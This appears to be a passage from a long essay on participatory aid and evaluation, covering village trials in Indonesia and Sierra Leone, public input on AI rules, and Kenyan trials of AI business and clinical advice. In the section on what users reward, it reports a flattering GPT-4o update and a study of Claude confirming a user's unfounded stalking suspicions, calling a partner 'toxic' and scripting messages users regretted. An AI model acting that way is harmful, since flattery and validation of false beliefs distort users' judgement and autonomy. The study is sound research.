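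Chambers later promoted a set of methods called participatory rural appraisal. Villagers might draw a map of their land on the ground, use seeds to show which households were poorest, or chart the months when food ran short, while the outsider mostly watched and listened.

The World Bank built large programmes around a related idea, community-driven development, in which a donor gives a village a grant and the villagers decide what to build and manage the work. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Bank spent $85 billion on this approach in its first two decades. In 2022 the Bank had $42.6 billion in active investments across 93 countries. Supporters expected cheaper construction and projects that matched what villages needed. Many also hoped that practice in making decisions together would weaken authoritarian village leaders.

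Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari collected essays objecting to participatory development in *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001). The contributors argued that participatory meetings can override the ways a community already makes decisions, and that group discussion often strengthens people who were already powerful. Economists call one version of this problem elite capture, which is when powerful local people take over a scheme's decisions or divert its benefits to themselves.

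One contributor, the anthropologist David Mosse, had worked as an adviser on a British-funded farming project in western India. He described how villagers learned what the project could provide and then asked for it. Suppose a village wants a clinic far more than tree seedlings, but knows that the project supplies seedlings and not clinics. It asks for seedlings, and the staff can report that their plan came from the people. Ferguson thought agencies described a country's problems to fit their own programmes, and in Mosse's account the recipients themselves described their needs to fit what the project offered.

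These accounts explain how consultation can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether it is still better than not asking. Answering those questions requires a comparison and a distinction between three kinds of participation. Recipients may choose what help they get, run the project that provides it, or monitor the people who run it.

### Choosing projects and choosing who is poor

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken tested whether a direct vote gives people more say than a meeting. In a programme funded by a World Bank loan, 9 to 15 hamlet representatives and various local leaders normally met to choose which projects their Indonesian village would propose. Olken chose by lottery which of 49 villages would vote instead. Every village drew up its list of candidate projects in the same way, then selected one general project and one that only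 women chose. About 80 percent of villagers voted, some twenty times as many people as usually came to meetings.

Voting did not change the types of general project that villages chose, such as roads or irrigation. But people in the villages that voted were much more satisfied with the project, thought the choice was fairer and said they were more willing to contribute labour or materials. These differences remained after Olken adjusted for the project itself and for how well it matched what each person had wanted.

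Voting moved the women's projects to poorer parts of the village, but the types of project became more like those the village elite preferred. Olken suggests that elites in the poorer areas had more influence over which ideas reached the ballot, which would have limited what villagers could vote for.

The extra satisfaction was a real benefit, and people may take better care of a road if they think the village chose it fairly. But a helper that measured only satisfaction would have concluded that voting produced better general projects, even though the kinds of project were the same.

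Instead of using phone data, as Togo's government did, aid programmes can let communities choose who receives help. *Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee, Olken and colleagues, compared three ways of selecting households for a one-off payment of about $3 in 640 Indonesian hamlets and neighbourhoods. In some places, officials scored households with a formula based on their possessions and housing. In others, residents met and ranked their neighbours from richest to poorest. The rest combined the two methods.

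The formula misclassified about 30 percent of households and the residents about 33 percent, judged by whether a household spent less than $2 per person a day. Yet residents were more satisfied with the community's choices and complained about them much less. They also seemed to define poverty differently, considering what a household could earn as well as what it currently spent. Counting the extra 3 percentage points as error assumes that the $2 line is the right definition of poverty.

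Alatas and colleagues also tested for elite capture by inviting only local leaders to half of the meetings. The leaders did not favour their own relatives, though the $3 at stake gave them little reason to. In a later study of larger Indonesian welfare programmes, several of the same researchers found that some officeholders and their relatives did receive more than their share. But they estimated that ending this would have increased the programmes' benefits by less than 1 percent.

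### Running a project in Sierra Leone

After the civil war of 1991 to 2002, Sierra Leone's government used a World Bank-funded project called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) to try to change who held power in villages. Some scholars blame the war partly on corrupt politicians and heavy-handed chiefs. In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel compared 118 villages chosen for the project by lottery with 118 that were not chosen.

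Each GoBifo village received $4,667, or about $100 per household, in a country where the average annual income had recently been $140 per person. The villagers set up a development committee and chose projects such as latrines, cement floors for drying crops, or training in a trade. Women and people under 35 had to be included in the work, and one of the three signatories to the village's bank account had to be a woman. Each facilitator served six villages, living in one and spending about a day a week in each. Training, management and monitoring together cost slightly more than the grants.

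To find out whether villages had become more democratic, Casey and colleagues looked at both what people said and how villages acted. After the project ended, they watched how villages responded to the offer of a matching grant, made a shared decision, and decided what to do with a donated tarpaulin. With 334 measures, some could look impressive by chance, so the researchers committed to a plan of analysis before looking at the results.

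| | Measures in the index | Average effect after four years | Average effect after eleven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project work, public facilities and economic activity | 39, later 30 | +0.298 SD | +0.204 SD |
| Local institutions, trust and participation | 155, later 63 | +0.028 SD | +0.059 SD |

Compared with the other villages in the trial, GoBifo villages had more and better public facilities, busier markets and households with more possessions. After four years, the average effect on institutions was too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.07 standard deviations. Women in GoBifo villages were no more likely than other women to attend or speak at community meetings once the project was over. Chiefdom officials had as much control over the new committees as over similar bodies in the other villages.

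Casey and colleagues contrast this with India, where the law reserves some village council seats for women and long-excluded castes. The quotas changed what the councils spent money on. One likely reason is that they gave these groups formal authority over a public budget, whereas GoBifo encouraged villages to include more people without directly challenging the chiefs.

Some critics thought four years was too short a time for institutions to change. The results after eleven years partly support them, because the effect on institutions had become statistically significant, though still small. It may not all be a delayed effect of the original project, because about half of the GoBifo villages had received another $1,300 in the meantime and the second survey used fewer measures. Casey and colleagues also asked 126 experts to predict the long-run results. Sierra Leonean policymakers were too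 optimistic, while academics were generally pessimistic.

The trial shows that villagers can manage a grant well, since very little money went missing and most of the benefits were shared fairly. It does not show how much participation contributed to the better facilities, because the comparison villages received neither money nor facilitators. A district official with $4,667 to spend in each village might have built similar latrines. Trials of similar programmes in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Liberia found broadly similar results.

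### Monitoring roads and clinics

Villagers have a reason to watch how officials spend a road grant, because they will have to use the road even if it is badly built. Olken (2007) tested whether they do in *Monitoring Corruption*, a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road. Engineers later dug samples out of each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built several test roads to account for materials lost during construction but not stolen. On average, 24 percent of the money was missing.

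A lottery selected nearly half of the villages for a government audit, and officials there learned before construction started that the audit was certain. The usual chance of an audit was about 4 percent. The audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, although project officials then gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

Olken used separate lotteries to choose where he would encourage ordinary villagers to monitor the project. Usually only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults, mostly from the village elite, attended the meetings where officials explained their spending. In some villages, Olken's team distributed hundreds of invitations. In others, it also gave out anonymous comment forms and had the results read at the meeting. Attendance rose by about 40 percent and villagers made hundreds of comments, but missing money fell on average by only a small and statistically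 insignificant amount.

The invitations did reduce theft from wages. Workers know what they were paid and want the rest of it. The invitations had no effect on theft of materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Spending a day checking gravel deliveries benefits the whole village, so each person has a reason to leave it to somebody else. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. When village officials were involved, they could direct the forms to their supporters.

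The two methods may also have interacted in a way that the average effects don't show. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect auditors to do it. If this is right, villagers may be a good substitute for auditors where the government can't send any. A new trial of this idea would be more convincing than a reanalysis.

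Two trials of monitoring in Ugandan clinics had very different results. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural clinics. In half the areas, local organisations gave residents and staff a report card on the clinic's performance, then helped them agree on improvements that residents would monitor. After a year, the death rate among children under five was about a third lower than in comparison areas, and the clinics were treating 20 percent more outpatients.

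A later trial did not reproduce this large effect, which would have made a few community monitoring meetings one of the best bargains in public health. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a similar programme in 376 health centres and found only modest improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction. People did not use the centres more, and child deaths did not fall. Ugandan clinics had improved in the decade between the two trials, so there may have been fewer problems that pressure from patients could fix. Chance may also have exaggerated the result from the 50 clinics. The later trial is the better guide to what a similar programme would achieve now, because it is larger and more recent.

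### Why power seldom moved

Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed almost 500 studies for the World Bank in *Localizing Development* (2013). They distinguished participation that people organise themselves from participation that a government or donor organises for them. Tanzania's Ruvuma villages were an example of the first kind until the ruling party banned their association. In the second kind, participants tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and were more often men. Mansuri and Rao concluded that local participation works best alongside a capable state that responds to what people say, and is a poor replacement for one.

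The trials mostly fit this conclusion. Asking people made them more satisfied and more likely to consider a decision fair, even when the decision stayed the same. Villages used the money and help they received to build useful things. But the people in charge usually stayed in charge, because a seat on a temporary committee did not let anyone remove a chief or stop an official's pay. India's quotas, and the Ugandan newspapers that printed how much each school was due, gave people leverage over those in authority that lasted after the meeting ended.

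### How AI developers consult people

Three groups have had some say in AI: an assistant's users, members of the public, and the people a specialised AI system is meant to serve. Each group answers different questions, and their answers don't automatically determine what a developer does.

| | Who answers | What they are asked about | Does the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Users who choose to respond, and paid raters | How good an answer was, or which of two was better | No, but the company may use it in training |
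| Public input on rules | Usually a recruited sample of about 1,000 people | How a model should behave in general | No, the company decides what to adopt |
| Participatory design | Mostly people who will use the system or create its data | A particular system, often its data or its performance | Varies, but researchers usually set the terms |

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that everyone AI affects should have a right to help govern it. They judge consultation by a "ladder" that the American planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. It rises from manipulation, through informing and consulting people, to partnership and citizen control. Their version for AI has four levels, with optional surveys and feedback forms on the lowest.

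The ladder helps distinguish asking people for opinions from giving them power, but it doesn't show that a higher rung produces better help. In Java's road projects, government auditors reduced theft more than villagers did. Mushkani and colleagues themselves accept that fields such as healthcare may need technical oversight that limits what participants can decide.

### What users reward

Ratings can have more influence than their place on the ladder suggests. An Indonesian official could read a comment form and ignore it, while a thumbs-up can help change the assistant, as it did in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. But users don't decide how much their ratings count, and they usually rate advice before they know whether it worked.

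Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, investigated whether users also approve of conversations that could leave them less in control of their own lives. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, did the work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or leads to moral judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's own values. They looked for three warning signs:

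- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that relatives and government agents are stalking them.
- **Borrowed judgements:** Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says that the user must leave, without asking what the user values in a relationship.
- **Borrowed actions:** Claude writes message after message to a romantic interest, with instructions on when to send each one, and the user appears to send them unchanged.

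An AI classifier rated 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on such a short scale. Anthropic reports that severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. The figures were 1 in 2,100 for judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

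These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

The researchers also looked for actual harm, as well as the potential for it. They found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. In another 0.018 percent, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

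Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted someone else's judgement as their own, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Unlike people who regret sending a message, people who still believe a false story don't know that anything went wrong, so they have no reason to complain.

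The comparison is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. But the pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

It is less clear whether training on human preferences makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the best answers with a preference model, the kind of system that scores answers during training. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the full set, so the preference model did not correct the problem. It also did not show the bias found in users' ratings, perhaps because it had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness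 as well as helpfulness.

One could object that the study treats ordinary requests for help as a danger. Claude rarely pushed users into anything. They asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and it obliged. A shy person may be glad to have a script, and it seems patronising to count that as a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to others is not harmful in itself, which is one reason they measured the potential for harm. The cases where users expressed regret are harder to dismiss, because those users said themselves that the help had been wrong for them.

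Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether people's use of Claude changed or whether different people began leaving ratings. It suggests following users across several conversations, interviewing them and running randomized trials. A simpler improvement would be to ask users for a second rating a week or two later, once they have had time to act on the advice and see what happened.

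### Public input on a model's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training an AI model. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used an online platform to submit 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's suggestions. The organisers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rewrote the most widely supported ones in a form suitable for training.

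About half of the public's principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Asking the public did not obviously reduce quality. A small model trained on the public version did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

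Anthropic did not release this model, but in 2024 it added a principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The public's views therefore influenced a commercial product, though the company chose which of them to use.

OpenAI later ran similar exercises. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods for deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people from several countries to compare possible answers to contentious requests, then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. Most people's preferences agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI accepted some changes and rejected others.

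A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share who support a rule to within about 3 percentage points, even for a product with more than a billion users. Whom the sample represents matters more than its size, and Americans can't speak for users in India or Brazil. As with the ballots in Indonesian villages, it also matters who writes the questions and decides which suggestions go forward.

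A company could partly bind itself by promising in advance to adopt any principle that wins enough support, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Making every result binding would be risky, since a majority might support a rule that harms a minority or makes the model dangerous. A promise to explain refusals avoids that risk and would let participants see what happened to their answers.

### Who takes part in designing AI

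Researchers who build an AI system for a hospital or a charity can involve people much earlier than a company that asks for ratings can. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 such projects found their participants. Most recruited either the people who would use the system or those who would create and label its data. Fewer involved the people about whom the system would make decisions. The designers of one tool for healthcare workers left out patients because patients were harder to engage and less directly connected to the tool.

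The researchers usually started recruitment themselves, often through existing organisations. This is practical, but it probably favours people who already belong to a group or know its leaders, much as village meetings favoured the well connected. Many projects failed to record important details of how they recruited people, so outsiders can't easily judge whom the participants represented. Kim and colleagues chose the projects for their variety, so the sample does not show how common each practice is.

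Critics call the worst cases "participation washing", in which designers use consultation to make their own decisions look democratic. Kim and colleagues interviewed five AI researchers, who described more ordinary difficulties. Their institutions limited the time and effort they could put into participation, and a project's success depended heavily on the relationships the researchers had built. Kim and colleagues did not interview community members, but say later studies should.

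Some developers of AI systems have not yet decided which recipients to ask. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on agentic AI for social good, meaning systems that plan or act towards goals such as better healthcare or disaster relief. Of these papers, 82 named no location, and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. None of the 47 papers assigned to a group of goals that included education, equality and justice named a particular place or population, although laws and institutions vary greatly from place to place. Only 28 of the 112 papers reported any test with real users or in real conditions, and five of those tests were full deployments in the field.

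Nemkova and colleagues classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so some papers may name a place or describe consulting its residents in the full text. The survey also did not record whether the research teams had consulted anyone. Even so, a team cannot have asked a community what it needs if it had no particular community in mind.

Nemkova and colleagues recommend involving people before the main design choices, when they can still help define the problem and decide whether the system should exist. This would address Mosse's concern better than consulting them about a finished product, because they would not have to fit their requests to what the developer already offers. But it would also take more of their time and might produce nothing useful. Critics of participatory aid have long warned that such demands burden the poor most. Paying participants and telling them at the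 start which decisions they can change would help.

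## Trials of AI advice in Kenya, and who measures the results

Two groups of researchers in Kenya have tested whether AI advice makes people better off. In one trial, owners of small businesses could ask a chatbot what to do, and the researchers measured their profits. In the other, software checked clinicians' notes while they treated patients, and the researchers measured whether the patients recovered. Few AI projects in poor countries have measured results that matter to recipients.

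### A business mentor on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive an AI business mentor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered messages on WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But Otis and colleagues found that businesses doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse because of the mentor, while those doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5 percent, which is hard to detect when small businesses' incomes vary so much from month to month.

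The gap between stronger and weaker businesses is better established than the exact effect on either group. The estimated loss for weaker businesses was about 8 percent in an earlier version of the paper, and the estimated gain for stronger ones was just over 20 percent in the first version.

Otis and colleagues also changed their explanation. They first thought that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. Their later analysis found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it.

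An invented example shows how reasonable advice can hurt a business. A café owner sells 100 meals a day at 200 shillings each. Ingredients cost 140 shillings a meal, which leaves her 6,000 shillings a day. The mentor offers five ideas, including a 10 percent discount. At the new price she keeps 40 shillings a meal instead of 60, so she must sell 150 meals a day to earn what she did before. An owner who knows her costs will probably skip the discount and try another idea, but one who doesn't may choose it because it is the easiest.

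This account is plausible, but the lottery determined only who got the mentor, and owners chose for themselves which advice to follow. Weaker owners may have judged the ideas badly, or they may have been unable to afford the better ones, like the Kenyan farmer who can't buy the spray her app recommends. A mentor that asked about costs before suggesting a discount would help owners who judged ideas badly, but not those who couldn't afford the better ones.

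Newer models may well ask such questions without prompting. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with one, so it is unclear whether weaker businesses would still do worse with AI advice. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, lists overconfidence and less careful thinking among the possible harms of using AI. A more capable model would not necessarily reduce either, since people may check its advice less.

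### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat many patients on their own. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check their work. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, which she said she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

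In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. The second version runs automatically when a clinician finishes part of the patient's record. The software removes identifying details and sends the notes to an OpenAI model, with instructions based on Kenya's treatment guidelines. The model returns a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The clinician can read the explanation, copy suggestions into the record or ignore them.

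*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study done in partnership with OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits in 15 of the clinics. Doctors who reviewed records from these visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment than those without it. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in whether patients said they felt better afterwards.

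Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that the findings had changed the standard of care Penda expected. "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this," he said. His view was reasonable, because fewer errors should eventually mean healthier patients. But errors in a record are a proxy for what happens to patients, which a separate trial was already measuring.

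### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, they treated 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, or had a condition that the clinician had missed. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which clinicians had the tool.

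Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. Both results can be correct because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. An example with two invented clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

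| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 27 of 900 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 12 of 900 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 30 of 1,200 (2.5%) | 24 of 1,200 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted estimate is therefore better, but it is imprecise. In the real trial, the tool might have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one additional failure, so the trial did not show that AI Consult helped patients recover.

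The trial was also too small to give a conclusive answer. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, a far larger effect than the earlier study's fall in errors would suggest. They calculate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Six people died during the trial and 27 went to hospital. Independent reviewers linked none of these cases to the tool, but a trial this small can't rule out a rare harm.

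The records improved much more clearly. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care, but it could partly reflect better writing, since clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The trial found no improvement in several things clinicians did, such as giving antibiotics correctly to feverish patients or starting treatment for high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

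The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, published the results under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The title describes the reviewers' ratings fairly, but a busy health official might conclude that the tool had made patients healthier. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, was more careful when he told Epocrates, a medical reference service, that turning better decisions into "measurable patient benefit is much more challenging".

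One reason may be that clinicians often did not follow good advice. The doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert. They judged 92 percent of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of the cases, partly in more than half, and not at all in the rest. The doctors thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified only 28 percent of the time. As in the business trial, people given better advice did not always use it well.

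The trial may also understate what such a tool could do elsewhere. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, so the tool had fewer mistakes to catch than it would in a poorly run clinic. The tool used GPT-4o, which was about a year old at the time and which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. But better models would not automatically get clinicians to follow the advice or help patients who can't afford the treatment.

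AI Consult is cheap enough that even a small benefit could justify it. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and clinicians who used it prescribed about 15 cents less in antibiotics. These figures exclude the cost of building the software, running the records system and training staff. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both.

### The Millennium Villages

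Penda's staff helped run both studies of AI Consult, and two of the researchers on the trial hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help. These connections don't make the results wrong, and the trial had strong protections against bias. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the doctors who judged treatment failures did not know which patients' care had involved the tool. OpenAI had no part in designing the trial or analysing the results.

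The Millennium Villages Project, a well-known aid project, had weaker protections. From 2005, it provided fertiliser, mosquito nets, clinics, schools and wells together to villages in ten African countries, reaching about half a million people. Jeffrey Sachs led it, partly to show that tested remedies could lift villages out of extreme poverty if someone paid for enough of them at once.

The project did not select its villages by lottery, and at first it mainly compared conditions before and after its work began. Michael Clemens of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, and Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank pointed out that much of rural Africa was improving at the time. Mobile phones, for example, were spreading outside the project's villages as well as in them. A project that measures only its own villages will count changes that would have happened anyway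 as effects of its work.

In May 2012, Paul Pronyk, Sachs and colleagues reported in the medical journal the *Lancet* that deaths among children under five had fallen by 22 percent in the project's villages over three years. They calculated the decline as 7.8 percent a year, three times the national rate of 2.6 percent.

Clemens, Demombynes and two colleagues found errors in both numbers. The first set of deaths was from the five years before the project, and the second was from its first three years. The midpoints of those periods are four years apart, so a 22 percent fall works out at about 6 percent a year. The national rate came from older surveys that missed a recent, rapid fall in child deaths. Newer surveys showed that child survival had improved at least as quickly in the countries as a whole.

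Pronyk withdrew the claim within weeks. The paper had also compared the project's villages with others nearby and found a large benefit. But researchers didn't survey those other villages until three years after the project started, so nobody could be sure the two groups had been alike at the start.

Britain's aid department later funded an independent evaluation of a Millennium Villages site in northern Ghana, which surveyed project and comparison villages from the start. It found that some services had improved but found little effect on poverty, and concluded that the project was poor value for money. A 2018 study of ten sites was more favourable. Its authors included Sachs and Andrew Gelman, the statistician who had checked the Zambian figures on mosquito nets. They estimated that the project had improved 30 of 40 outcomes, especially in farming and health, but had not clearly raised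 how much families consumed. The villages met about a third of their targets.

The Millennium Villages probably helped people, but it will always be uncertain how much, because the project did not set up a good comparison when it began. Clemens and Demombynes could correct the claim about child deaths because governments publish household surveys. For most AI services, only the company or charity that runs them has detailed records.

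### Pilots that never grow up

Many AI projects do not yet have results that anyone could dispute. In an essay on AI and development, Morgan Fairless cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of charities that run community health worker programmes. These workers visit people at home in places with few clinics. About 60 percent of the programmes used an AI tool, but only one of 28 reported that it was meaningfully integrated with the public health system.

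A later update documented 44 programmes, and only a few were being rigorously evaluated. It was often hard to find out which model a tool used, let alone whether the tool worked.

Fairless calls the wider problem "pilotitis", in which organisations keep launching small trials that do not expand, whatever their results. Uganda's mobile-phone health pilots were an early example. Donors later became interested in blockchain, a technology for keeping shared digital records that is designed to prevent secret changes. A 2018 review of 43 uses of blockchain in development found no evidence of the results their promoters claimed.

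Donors like funding something new, and a pilot is much cheaper than running a service for years. A charity can also finish a pilot without persuading a government to maintain it. AI may worsen this bias toward pilots, because building a convincing chatbot now takes little time or money.

Some pilots do succeed. M-Pesa, the service that lets Kenyans send money by phone, began with £1 million each from the British government and the phone company Vodafone. Before planning the service, its designers had done what Easterly calls searching, and they had good reason to expect demand because people in Kenya were already using phone credit as a kind of money.

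### Four levels of evaluation

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) proposes a common standard for testing AI tools in poor countries. The institute wrote it with IDinsight, which does research for charities and governments, and the Agency Fund, which finances projects that help people act on their own goals. The playbook divides evaluation into four levels and sets a minimum for each that any organisation should be able to meet.

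The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* applies the levels to FarmerChat, an AI service from the nonprofit Digital Green that advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries.

| Level | Question | Minimum standard | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | Experts check its answers to 30–50 realistic questions, with at least one test for safety | Recall on a crop-advice test rose from 0.26 to above 0.5 |
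| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Record first use and repeat use | Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | Combine usage records with a short survey, and watch for an early sign of harm | About 7 in 10 users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on its advice |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | Compare users with similar people who lack it, on a fixed version | Randomized trials under way |

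Recall is the share of the correct advice that the model found, so even the improved system missed up to half of it on this test. Digital Green's higher sign-up rate shows that the registration form had been a nuisance, but it doesn't show whether harvests improved. Farmers who looked at picture stories stayed longer, which might mean they were interested or confused.

The survey answers are more informative, but some farmers would have acted similarly without FarmerChat, and others may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. Digital Green's chief executive, who co-wrote the article, accepts that answers like these can justify paying for a randomized trial but can't replace one. Digital Green is running its trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux.

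Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. AI Consult gave mostly sound advice, and clinicians with access to it kept better records, but its effect on patients remains unclear. Some Kenyan business owners earned less after acting on their mentor's advice, though an evaluation at the third level would probably have counted their willingness to act as progress. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, likewise emphasises in its *AI Evidence Playbook* that success depends on more than the model's performance, because AI interacts with people's behaviour, incentives and constraints in ways that are hard to predict.

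In December 2026, the Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduced a set of case studies, because organisations using the playbook had asked to see how others applied it. The standard is voluntary, so it will probably reach the most careful organisations first. Funders could extend its reach by funding a larger version of a tool only after its operator has met the minimum at the first three levels and planned how to test the fourth.

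### Are trials too slow for AI?

In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney suspects that hundreds of trials are testing AI tools that are already out of date. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), which he later wrote with several colleagues, found that AI now features in about one in five newly registered economics trials, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The AI trials they examined were due to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading companies to release more than three generations of models.

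The comparison group changes as well. If a researcher gives half of a village's farmers a special chatbot, the other half may start using a free one. The trial would then compare two AI tools, and could show no difference even if both were useful.

This is a serious objection to treating one trial as a permanent verdict on AI, but a weaker argument against running trials, because some findings depend more on people than on the model. Clinicians may also ignore good warnings from next year's model, and business owners will still have to decide which of its suggestions suit them.

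Trials can also be much faster. Google's classroom trial in Sierra Leone lasted eight weeks. Penda's clinicians treated all the patients in the AI Consult trial in less than three months, and follow-up took another two weeks, but the results appeared in a journal almost eleven months later. Hanney and colleagues propose that researchers post early results in a public register, which would have removed much of this delay. They also recommend testing the best available version of the tool alongside one that a poor country's government could afford to run, perhaps with a cheaper model.

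For tools that keep changing, the playbook recommends recording which version each person used and keeping a hold-out group of people who do not get the tool while it improves for everyone else. Researchers can then measure the effect of the whole service as it develops. However, the hold-out group goes without a tool that may be helping others, which is easier to defend while nobody knows whether it works.

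Researchers can also predict long-term results from several early measures, such as usage, knowledge and changes in behaviour. Economists call the combined prediction a surrogate index. It can save years if earlier studies have shown how those measures relate to the final outcome. But a new AI model may change that relationship, so researchers would need to check the index against real outcomes from time to time.

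Shorter trials have a serious weakness because some harms develop slowly. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians who rely on AI Consult for years may lose skills, a loss that two weeks of follow-up could not detect. Evaluators may need both quick tests of each new version and a few much longer studies of users.

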